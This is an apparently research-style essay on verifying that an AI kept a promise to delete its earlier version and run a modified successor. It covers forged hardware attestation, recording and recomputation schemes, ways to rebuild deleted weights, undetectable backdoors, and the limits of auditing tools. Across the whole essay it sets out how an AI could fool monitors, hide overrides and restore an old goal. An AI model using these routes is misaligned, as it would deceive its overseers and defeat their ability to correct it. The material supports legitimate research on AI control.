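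TEE.fail matters most for AI because it also defeated GPU attestation. Nvidia's system depends on the CPU's confidential virtual machines, which the researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek, said they had already broken. They could present another computer's GPU report as their own and pass the check while running programs without protection. A could use the same attack to send B valid reports about the successor while running the earlier version.

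Besides reading data, DDRop let its developers change the launch measurement on a fully updated Intel system, so that a virtual machine they controlled passed as a trusted one. Fabricked did not require opening the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that the attack let a malicious host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports, and that it worked every time.

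Attacks that read protected memory also weaken key destruction as evidence of deletion. If A could read the weights or their key at any time before the deletion, it could have made an ordinary copy. The hardware would then destroy its own key and report this accurately, while A still had the weights.

Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel's 2025 security announcement, *TEE.fail*, left its earlier position on such attacks unchanged. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan a fix, and it gave the team behind Battering RAM the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. AMD has made exceptions, such as the updates it issued in December 2025 (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*) against a different attack that required physical access, which it also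 considered out of scope.

Software updates cannot remove the weakness behind TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces it to the CPU's memory encryption, which always produces the same output for the same data at the same address. Intel's SGX for personal computers avoided this by varying the encryption with each write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for better hardware was not realistic as of 2026.

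B can calculate how much these attacks reduce the value of a report. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is cheating, and let f be the chance that a cheating A can forge a report. After B receives a valid report, the chance that A is cheating is

0.3f / (0.3f + 0.7)

If f is 1, B learns nothing and its estimate stays at 30%. When B stood to gain 10 or lose 90, it needed an estimate below 10%, which requires f to be less than about 26%. If B stood to lose 990 instead, f would have to be less than about 2.4%. An AI that owns factories can easily afford a $200 device, so B could justify assuming such low values of f only if it had guards or sensors around the servers. B would need these for as long as it relied on the reports and, for key destruction, from the start of training.

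### Recording and recomputing

A and B may not be able to find a chip that they both trust, even with guards. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture. The survey found that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Cankaya has proposed a system for rival states that would avoid the need for such a chip, and A and B could use it as follows:

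1. B installs *network taps*, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, on every cable between A's data centre and the outside world.
2. The taps compute a hash of each message and send B only the hashes, with the time of each. A stores the messages themselves.
3. Later, B picks some of the hashes at random. A must supply the matching messages, and it cannot alter them because the hashes would no longer match.
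4. A secure facility, disconnected from all networks, runs the successor's weights on the recorded inputs and compares the results with the recorded outputs. It tells B only whether they match.

A might worry that B's taps would send B more than hashes. Cankaya and colleagues address this with an optical splitter, a simple piece of glass that divides a beam of light. The splitter gives A a copy of everything the taps send to B, so A can compute the hashes itself and confirm that B received nothing else. The taps also need random numbers that neither side can choose, to replace parts of messages in which A could hide data. A and B can create these by each committing to a number before seeing the other's and then combining the two.

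Cankaya and colleagues designed the system for data centres with 100,000 or more AI chips. They expect developing a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The system would need a lot of storage for its records, though. Chatbots often send each fragment of text as a separate message with about 200 bytes of packaging, so a data centre producing a million fragments a second would generate about 17 terabytes of packaging a day. That would fill 500 terabytes of storage in about a month.

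### How many messages B has to check

B can use the same sampling rule as for a memory test to work out how many messages to check. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of detecting cheating if it affects 0.1% of the records, however many records there are. This would catch A if it regularly used the earlier version to run its factories. But A might need the earlier version for only ten important orders among ten million messages. The same 3,200 checks would then have about a one in 300 chance of finding any of the ten, and B would have to recompute about a quarter of all the messages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

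A small chance of detection may still be enough to deter A. Cankaya bases the system on the idea of a *covert adversary*, a party that cheats only if it expects not to be caught. Such a party will not cheat if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

With a one in 300 chance of detection, the loss from being caught would have to be more than 300 times A's possible gain to deter A. B could impose a loss that large only if A had a great deal to lose. If the ten orders gave A permanent control of B's assets, A might no longer care whether B found out.

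### When honest results do not match

Running the same network twice on the same input can give different outputs. GPUs round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order may depend on the type of GPU, the software and the other requests the GPU is handling. A tiny difference can change one word of an answer, which may change the rest. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so A has to record the random numbers it used.

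If A fixes all these conditions, the facility can reproduce each output bit for bit, and any mismatch needs an explanation. Otherwise, B has to allow some mismatches. Suppose about one in 1,000 checks on honest outputs fails. In 3,200 checks, B should expect about three failures from an honest A and about six from an A that also cheats on 0.1% of messages. An honest A would produce six or more failures in about one in ten such tests, so B could not safely accuse A. With 100,000 checks, B should expect about 100 failures from an honest A and 200 from a cheating one, a difference that chance alone would almost never produce.

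Zhou measured how consistently nine models from seven providers reproduced their own outputs. In 15,120 comparisons, consistency varied by a factor of 5.8 between models, so B could not use one tolerance for all of them. Zhou also uses the sampling rule in reverse, taking the number of checks a system has passed to calculate an upper bound on the share of its outputs that could differ from the declared model's.

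Some outputs would match even if A had run the wrong weights. For example, the earlier version and the successor might both answer "yes" to the same question. Cankaya suggests also recording hashes or summaries of the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer, because these would differ even when the answers were the same.

Some failures will come from faults rather than cheating, and a dishonest A could blame a fault whenever B caught it. Cankaya therefore recommends testing the system for typical errors before anyone relies on it. The two sides should also agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, with A disclosing more at each stage until they find the cause.

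### What crosses the boundary

Cankaya and colleagues explain that taps at the edge of a data centre can prevent A from secretly sending out the earlier version's results, but can't stop A from running it inside. Further taps between the servers could record more of the work directly. B would also have to draw the boundary carefully. If A's factories were inside it, the earlier version could give them orders without going through the taps, so B would also need to monitor the cables between the data centre and the factories.

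The system also depends on people watching the building, since A could otherwise add a cable or a radio transmitter. Cankaya expects the two sides to monitor everybody who enters and leaves, and to check for unusual radio signals and sounds. The taps cannot detect weights that A sent out before B installed the taps. Cankaya and colleagues also exclude computers outside the monitored building from their design.

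### Proving a calculation without repeating it

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need for the secure facility. A would first give B a hash of the successor's weights, h. For each input x and output y that B wanted to check, A would produce a proof of this statement:

A knows weights w such that hash(w) = h and network(w, x) = y

B could check the proof without seeing the weights or running the network. Unless A broke the cryptography, it could produce valid proofs only for outputs that the successor would have given. B would still need taps or some other way to record the messages, because otherwise A could supply proofs for inputs and outputs it had never used.

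Checking a proof is usually fast. In Zhou's system for AI agents, verification takes 13.8 milliseconds with zero-knowledge proofs, compared with about 0.1 milliseconds with ordinary signatures and hashes. Producing a proof about a large neural network is much harder, because the proof has to cover billions of calculations. Most proof systems also work with whole numbers, so A would have to run a version of its network adapted to them or show that the rounding made no important difference. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "plan B" for use "if and when they mature", and relies on recomputation in a secure facility until then.

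A valid proof would show that the successor's weights produced a particular output. But like attestation and recomputation, it would not show whether a copy of the earlier version remained on an unplugged drive.

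## Could the earlier version be rebuilt after its copies are deleted?

A could rebuild its earlier version from much less than a full copy. If the promised change was small, a file of about half a gigabyte could restore the old weights almost exactly, and further training could bring back similar behaviour without any stored file. B can make this harder by requiring A to build the successor in a particular way, but no test of the successor's outputs can show that the old behaviour cannot be recovered.

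The table lists the main rollback paths for an AI with 70 billion weights, whose full checkpoint takes up 140 gigabytes.

| What A keeps | Approximate size | What else A needs | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short formula for the change, if one exists | 0.5 GB | the successor | the old weights, apart from rounding |
| The old values of the weights that changed, if 5% to 30% did | 16 to 51 GB | the successor | the exact old weights |
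| One bit of difference for each weight | 9 GB | the successor | a close approximation |
| A copy compressed to four bits per weight | 35 GB | nothing | a close approximation |
| The training data and code | a few terabytes, or nothing if they are public | enough computing power to train again | a similar AI |
| A smaller model trained on the old one's outputs | 14 GB for 7 billion weights | nothing | a less capable AI that behaves similarly |
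| Nothing | 0 | the successor and some further training | some of the old behaviour |

### Files of differences

A network keeps its weights in *matrices*, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A common way to modify a finished model cheaply is *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each large one:

W′ = W + PQ

Here W is the old matrix and W′ the new one. Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, and the change has a *rank* of 16. Then P has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and Q has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Their product is as large as W, so the change can affect every weight, but P and Q together contain only

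2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers

W contains 67,108,864 numbers, and P and Q together are about 0.4% of its size. Subtracting PQ from W′ gives back W. If every matrix in A's network had this shape and A changed them all in this way, the file storing every P and Q would be about 550 megabytes.

The subtraction can be slightly off because the computer rounds W′ when storing it. A can avoid this by keeping the old values themselves. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) use the same idea in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* to send updated weights between computers. Each update lists only the weights that changed and their new values, so the receiving computer's copy matches bit for bit. For a model with 7 billion weights, an update took 140 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full model. But each update covered only one step of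 training, during which about 99% of the weights stayed the same.

A complete modification changes more of the weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and found that it had changed between about 5% and 30% of the weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero differed from its starting point in only 14% of its weights, even after more than 8,000 training steps. They ignored differences of up to 0.00001, so an exact file would have to list somewhat more weights. At two bytes per changed weight, plus one bit for every weight to mark whether it changed, A would need 16 to 51 gigabytes.

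These changes had over 99% of the highest possible rank, so no P and Q much smaller than the matrix could describe them. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, so a list of old values would be nearly as long as a full copy. A could still save space because fine-tuned weights usually stay close to the originals. *ZipLLM* (2025) compares two models bit by bit and records a 1 wherever they differ. Most of the result is zeros, which compress well, and applying it to one model recovers the other exactly.

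If A can accept an approximation, one bit per weight may be enough to rebuild the earlier version. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) records only whether each weight went up or down and a typical size of change for each row or column. *Seeing Delta Parameters as JPEG Images* (2025) puts such files at one sixteenth the size of a 16-bit model.

If the old and new weights are unrelated, for example because A trained the successor from new random starting weights, a record of the differences takes up as much space as the earlier version, and A might as well keep a copy. Adding random noise to the old weights does not have the same effect if A generated the noise from a short seed, because A could keep the seed and subtract the noise later.

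B also can't assume that a file below some minimum size is harmless. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on school maths problems from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers (26 bytes). The rest of the update came from fixed random matrices and the model's own weights. Before the deal, A could try to train a similar update that turned the successor back towards its old goal. A file that small would fit in the memory that even a very thorough wipe doesn't cover. But supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%, and improving a skill the model already partly had may be easier than changing its goals.

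### Training the earlier version again

A could delete every copy and then repeat the original training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion *tokens*, the fragments of text that language models read. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so training a model with 70 billion weights on the same amount of text would take about 2.3 × 10^23 operations. A thousand GPUs, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would finish in about a week. The retrained model would behave much like the earlier version, but its weights would differ unless A had also recorded every random choice and reproduced the original rounding.

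Repeating only the last stage of training would take far less computation than repeating all of it. Many AIs begin as a general model, sometimes a public one, which their makers then adapt. Mukherjee and colleagues ran reinforcement learning twice from the same starting weights, with the same data and settings. In the second run, they updated only the weights that had changed in the first. The two runs produced identical values for 94.0% of the weights with one training method and 90.5% with another, and all the weights agreed to within 0.0001. If A's old goal came from a stage like this, A could delete the earlier version and still recover it almost exactly from the starting model, the data and a list of which weights to train.

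A could also use *distillation*, which trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), networks with random starting weights learned to match their teachers' outputs almost perfectly. If A distilled its earlier version before making the promise, the new model would share no weights with the original, so B would not recognise it by comparing files. A could also keep only a large record of the earlier version's outputs and train the new model later.

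Distillation copies only what appears in the outputs. When Lee and colleagues distilled models that had learned to suppress an ability, the new models mostly did not acquire it. A goal that the earlier version openly pursued would be much more likely to carry over, because it would have affected many of the recorded outputs.

### What remains in the successor's weights

The successor may itself contain enough to recover the earlier version. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed this for models that share an ancestor. If somebody uses LoRA to make several models from the same original, each is the sum of the original and a different low-rank change. Their method works as follows:

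1. Average the modified models to get a first guess at the original.
2. Subtract this guess from each modified model, and keep only the low-rank part of what remains as an estimate of that model's change.
3. Subtract each estimated change from its model, average the results to get a better guess, and repeat.

Horwitz and colleagues recovered the weights of Mistral-7B, a language model, almost exactly from 12 modified versions of it in one test and 8 in another. The calculation can take under five minutes on a group of desktop GPUs. If A had made several successors for different jobs, deleting the original would achieve little. But the method needs more than one successor, and the researchers left open whether anything similar would work after training that changes all the weights freely.

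Rounding a model's weights can also undo a change made to them. *Machine unlearning* means altering a finished model so that it loses particular knowledge, usually by making small changes to the weights to avoid damaging other abilities. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that compressing the model to four bits per weight leaves so few possible values that the old and new weights often round to the same one. The compressed successor is then nearly the same as a compressed copy of the earlier version.

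Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, found one reason that four-bit quantization can undo unlearning. The training software stored weights in a 16-bit format whose possible values are further apart for larger numbers. Rounding erases a change of 0.00001 to a weight near 0.5, where the gap between values is about 0.004, but not to a weight near 0.001, where the gap is about 0.000008. As a result, 83% to 95% of the weights never changed, and most of the unlearning was in weights close to zero, which some four-bit formats then rounded to the same values as before unlearning.

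Yuan and Yuan tested this on Llama-2-7B after it had unlearned a set of news articles. With ordinary rounding, compression brought its score for repeating the articles word for word back up to 30.2. When they instead rounded up or down at random, with odds that made the average correct, the score after compression was 0.09. The unlearning in these tests had run longer than necessary. When they stopped it earlier, compression raised the score by about 25 points with ordinary rounding and 2 with random rounding.

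Other unlearning methods have the same weakness to different degrees. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), four-bit compression raised one method's score on a test of remembered text from 0 to 71.27, compared with 94.02 for the original model at the same compression. The paper's own method scored 0.87. B could therefore compress the successor in several ways and test it each time, but passing would show only that those ways of restoring the earlier version had failed.

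### How much training brings removed knowledge back

Most experiments on restoration give an attacker the weights and some text on the missing subject, then measure how much training the model needs to recover. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) took three models that had unlearned hazardous biology and retrained them on 100 examples for up to 100 steps. Its unlearning method slowed recovery, but accuracy still reached 58.4%, compared with 64.5% after unlearning with an older method. The questions have four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would score about 25%.

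Lee and colleagues showed that a model can retain an ability even when its outputs don't show it. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs, on both Korean and English text, until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A network with random starting weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

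Making removal last therefore seems to require changes during the original training, or a new start. Researchers have tried several approaches:

- *Filtering* leaves out text on the subject before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of biology text, whereas attackers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.
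- *Removable weights* confine the subject to one part of the network. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, let text labelled as biology change only certain weights, then set those weights to zero when training finished.
- *Suppression during training* repeatedly pushes the model away from the subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and, after every 50 ordinary steps, added one that made the model worse at predicting some of the text they had removed.

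Shilov and colleagues, and separately Glarou and Jaggi, compared their methods with RMU. RMU is a common unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal signals on the chosen subject. The table shows how many tokens each model needed to recover to the level of a model trained on everything.

| Method | Medicine, 1 billion weights (Glarou and Jaggi) | Biology, 254 million weights (Shilov and colleagues) |
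|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.15 million | 13 million |
| Filtering | 0.10 million | 85 to 92 million |
| Removable weights | not tested | 92 million |
| Suppression during training | 2.09 million | not tested |

The figures for filtering differ by a factor of more than 800, so comparisons between methods make sense only within a column. The two teams used different training text and filtered it differently, and Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered.

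Undoing suppression took 20 times as much retraining as undoing filtering alone, and this advantage grew with the size of the model. But the retraining used only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text Glarou and Jaggi originally trained on. At the GPU speed assumed above, one GPU could do this in about half a minute. That might discourage somebody with little computing power, but it would hardly slow down an AI with its own data centre.

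Lee and colleagues' method for finished models, called UNDO, costs more but could suit A's promise better. It starts with a model that has unlearned something, partly overwrites the weights with noise, and then repairs the damage by distillation:

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_old + αβN

θ_old stands for the weights after unlearning, N for the noise and β for its strength. Raising α from 0 to 1 moves the network from its old weights towards random ones. At its strongest, UNDO produced networks that resisted relearning as well as networks retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much compute. These tests used small models and simple subjects, including Korean and multiplication.

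B could ask A to distil the successor into a network with entirely new starting weights. Storing the earlier version as a file of differences from the successor would then save little space, and compressing the successor would not recover the old weights. But A could still have kept a compressed copy of the earlier version, a model distilled from it, or its original training data.

### What tests of unlearning can prove

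People who ask a company to remove their data from a model face a problem much like B's. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to check whether the company has done so. These checks are either *behavioural*, based on the model's answers, or *parametric*, based on its weights or quantities calculated from them. The survey also distinguishes *exact* unlearning, which gives the same range of models as retraining without the data, from *approximate* unlearning, which only comes close. It warns that a company could publish only the checks it passed, or deceive a checker while keeping the data's influence in the model.

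Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that no score based on a trained network's outputs can show that data have gone from it, however good the test questions are. Someone could take any model that passes the test and add everything the original model calculated internally, connected to the output with weights of zero. The combined model would give exactly the same answers and get the same score, but it would still contain all the old information.

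Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found this in practice. They edited one layer of an image classifier to remove a response that an attacker had planted, and the attack's success rate fell to between 1.5% and 7.8%. A single training step on 128 images, eight of them from the attacker, raised the rate to between 76% and 100%. They recommend comparing every internal layer with those of models retrained without the data. For A's promise, though, there may be no suitable model to compare with, because the old goal may not have come from any identifiable part of the training data.

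The way a model is computed can sometimes prove that deleted data no longer affects it, even when its outputs cannot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers from hand-designed features, followed by steps with exact formulas. The training data affected the final weights only through stored sums and a few choices that the program could recheck. To delete an image, the program subtracted its contribution and rechecked those choices. In 2,400 deletion requests, the result always matched full retraining, apart from rounding. But these classifiers labeled only 49% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard test. Using an already trained network for the features raised this to 98%, but the guarantee then no longer covered the data used to train that network. The study did not test language models.

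Exact unlearning is also possible for large models if their developers plan for it. Xue and colleagues describe SISA, a method that splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines the results. To remove some data, the developer retrains only the model that used it.

B could ask A to train the successor from agreed random weights on agreed data, recording every step. B could then recompute randomly chosen stretches of the training and confirm that the record ended with the successor's hash. This would be good evidence that A had not hidden the old weights inside the successor, but it would not show that A had deleted the old checkpoint.

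### Does the exact earlier version have to come back?

B would lose its factories to any AI that controlled them and pursued A's old goal, no matter what weights it had. So q, the probability that B must keep below one in ten, covers every version that would break the deal.

The exact version may matter more to A. Judged by A's old goal, a restored AI that ran the factories slightly less well would still be worth having, but one with a slightly different goal might be nearly worthless. An AI with complicated values has more reason to keep its exact weights than one with an easily specified goal, such as making paperclips, which can rely on retraining.

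The experiments on reversal mostly concern knowledge, which may be harder to restore than a goal. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), researchers made three models unlearn well-known algorithms and asked them to work the algorithms out again. Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model, and more detailed hints generally improved recovery. A model that has lost a goal could not work it out from facts about the world, but a single sentence might be enough to describe the goal. Reinforcement learning also needs little information. Morris and colleagues calculate that a model that makes k attempts at a problem and learns only whether each was right receives at most k useful bits. None of these experiments tried to restore an AI's old goals, so the amount of training required is unknown.

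Deletion cannot remove this last route, because B also knows A's old goal and may have written it into the agreement. The successor would not want its old goal back, so the danger comes from anyone or anything else that can change its weights. B therefore has to find out who and what can retrain or replace the successor, as well as what files A has kept.

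## Could the modified weights contain a hidden override?

The modified weights could contain a hidden override, and B might not find it even with a complete copy of them. Cryptographers have proved that, for some simple kinds of network, no practical test can distinguish a network with a hidden override from one without. Auditors have found many of the hidden behaviours that researchers planted in language models, but they found fewer when the models were trained more strongly to conceal them. B can learn more by checking how A made the successor, although an override could still come from data or starting weights that A supplied.

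### Overrides outside the weights

The simplest override would be in the code that runs the model and would leave the weights unchanged. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's weights from tampering with that code. Tampering with the code is ordinary malware, which an attacker can even put in the model's file so that it starts when somebody loads the model. A could use such malware to change what the successor does when it receives a signal.

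A could also put an override in several other places:

- The successor may read *instructions* before each task, and A could replace them with a description of its old goal.
- A note in the successor's *stored memory* could have no effect until a later session. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that text from outside could plant such notes in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.
- Any *update channel* that can install improved weights can also install different ones.
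- *Firmware*, the built-in software of chips and drives, runs beneath the operating system and could alter what the successor receives or sends.

B can check these places by reading code and comparing hashes, and attestation can help confirm that A's machines loaded the agreed software. This is a lot of work, but people can say what each line of a program is for, which nobody can do for each of 70 billion weights. Researchers call an override in the weights a *backdoor*, and whatever sets it off a *trigger*. The trigger might be a phrase, a kind of task or a situation, such as a certain date.

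### Backdoors that no practical test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier, a network that approves or rejects loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change any application very slightly so that the classifier reverses its decision. The backdoor is *undetectable* if every test that runs in a feasible time gives nearly the same results on honest and backdoored classifiers:

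|P(test flags a backdoored classifier) − P(test flags an honest one)| ≈ 0

The paper proves this for two levels of access:

| | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank can examine | answers to its own questions | all the weights and training data |
| What the proof assumes | one-way functions exist | lattice problems are hard (first kind) or the planted clique problem is hard (second kind) |
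| What the company tampers with | the finished classifier | only the random numbers for training |
| Whether seeing triggered inputs helps outsiders make more | no | yes |

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. *Lattice problems* involve finding short distances in grids with many dimensions, and cryptographers use them for encryption that should resist quantum computers. The *planted clique problem* is to find a group of points, all joined to one another, that somebody has hidden in a random network.

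The result that applies to any classifier relies on digital signatures. The company adds a check that responds only to inputs with a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the key. An expert who read the weights might notice the check, since the paper's construction does not hide it. But even with the weights, an expert without the key could not feasibly find an input on which the classifier behaves differently from the original.

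The networks with one hidden layer have a first layer of random numbers that training never changes. The company can run the agreed training program on the agreed data and still plant a backdoor through its choice of those numbers. To detect the backdoor, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

Neither result covers an ordinary language model whose weights B can read. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out a weakness in the lattice version: someone without the key can find inputs that fool the network even more effectively than inputs made with the key.

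Their own backdoor works in deeper networks, provided the first layer is random and fixed and the later layers never stretch or shrink the differences between inputs too much. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish these networks from honest ones, because their weights follow almost the same probability distribution. The key lets its holder find, for any input, a very different one that the network treats as nearly the same, which is a narrower power than restoring an old goal.

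Bogdanov and colleagues also describe 2024 research that extended undetectable backdoors to a class of language models. The method requires cryptography that is far too slow for practical use, and even the models without a backdoor have to contain deliberately scrambled programs. It is therefore still unknown whether an AI like A could hide an undetectable override in a normal successor.

### How good a search would have to be

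Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that the successor has an override. Suppose also that B's search misses an override with probability m and never flags an honest successor. A search that finds nothing then changes B's estimate as much as a hardware report that a cheating A could forge with probability m. B therefore accepts the deal only if m is less than about 26% when it stands to lose 90, or less than about 2.4% when it stands to lose 990. If a backdoor is undetectable, m is close to 1 and B's estimate stays at about 30%, however long it searches.

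The value of m has to be right for the override A would actually choose. A can run every published test on its successor and keep changing the successor until it passes them all. Researchers who audit honest companies' models also have trouble interpreting a clean result. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* lists two major challenges, one of which is how to rule out problems that an audit did not find.

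A search that flags honest successors would also make B reject good deals. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a LessWrong post, argues that ordinary models have many harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors. A model that switches language after the words "Respond Spanish:" is, in a sense, responding to a trigger. The post concludes that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. B is better placed than most defenders because it knows A's old goal.

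### Audits for hidden behaviour

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered its objective. In another 2025 exercise, auditors could not identify deliberately underperforming models just by questioning them.

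Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator so that they could repeat the test many times. They gave each version of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then listed ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

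| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal signals towards honesty | 22.3% |

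With the best of these tools, m would be 42%, and a failed search would lower B's estimate from 30% to about 15%. The models' training made an even bigger difference. Average success across the tools was 51.3% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, but only 22.2% on models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training. At the lower rate, a failed search would lower B's estimate only to 25%.

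Tools that examine a model's internal signals raised the agent's success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by 3.8 percentage points on the hardest group. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes followed false leads from these tools or failed to recognise what a correct clue meant.

One of the 14 behaviours closely resembled a hidden override. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary conversation rarely revealed this. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users from Anthropic. The agent found the behaviour this way in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with the weaker training against confessing.

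Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so these figures don't show how often the agent would accuse an honest one. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two harmless versions for comparison. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results.

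The researcher classified all five models correctly. Petri's summaries and scores alone revealed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence on the other two was missed among thousands of conversations. The saboteurs also had no training in concealment. The researcher put the chance of sabotage below 50% for the harmless models, which was low enough to win the game. But B needs an estimate below 10% to accept the deal, so an honest A could fail such an audit.

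### Searching for the trigger

Another search method looks for the trigger itself. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor, and that simple prompting can often make them repeat those examples, including the trigger. Microsoft's scanner collects these fragments and tests which ones produce unusual attention patterns in the model. The scanner does not need the exact phrase, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

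The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). If it did as well on A's successor, a clean result would reduce B's estimate from 30% to about 5%, low enough for the smaller deal. But a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have a 5.5% chance of passing all 13. The 41 models also gave a fixed response to their triggers, whereas A's old goal would affect many different decisions. Microsoft says its method works less well when the response varies.

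The memorised examples are not always easy to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) let a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter write freely 512 times, and only one of the outputs was related to the backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method of looking for triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted original from those of the suspect, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each fragment of text in the model's vocabulary. It compares the results with those for several clean models made from the same original. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked fragment was part of the trigger. A related test flagged none of six clean models.

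But the method failed on all eight backdoored models that Khilar trained to defeat it, and their backdoors worked as well as before. The ordinary tests used models with fewer than a billion weights. Khilar also cites an earlier method that detects poisoned models from their weights. It was perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights but not much better than guessing on models with 7 billion.

B may not have a trusted original to compare with the modified weights. If A made the successor by modifying its earlier version, that version is the natural one to compare against, but B would have to do so before A deleted it. The comparison would show what A had changed, but would not reveal a backdoor already in the earlier version.

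Some backdoors are activated by a kind of task, such as writing verse, rather than by a trigger phrase. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, studied models that inserted biased content whenever they did such a task. Their method compares a model with its original version on 141 tasks, picks the three where their predictions differ most, and looks for new text that keeps appearing. They tested it on 216 poisoned models and report that it raised few false alarms and worked better the more reliably a model produced the biased content. But the method assumes that the affected task is on the auditor's list and that the same kind of text recurs.

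B knows A's old goal, which should help it work backwards to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that are situations, such as "the year is 2028", given the backdoored action. Their methods worked in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

Noticing a trigger when it appears may be easier than finding it beforehand. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched to French or German after a trigger, using *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's internal signals into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, although these were not always the features that controlled the switch. B could use such features as an alarm but would need examples of the trigger to choose them. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that detectors trained without the trigger have also given accurate warnings in laboratory models. An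 alarm on A's machines would protect B only while A left it running.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

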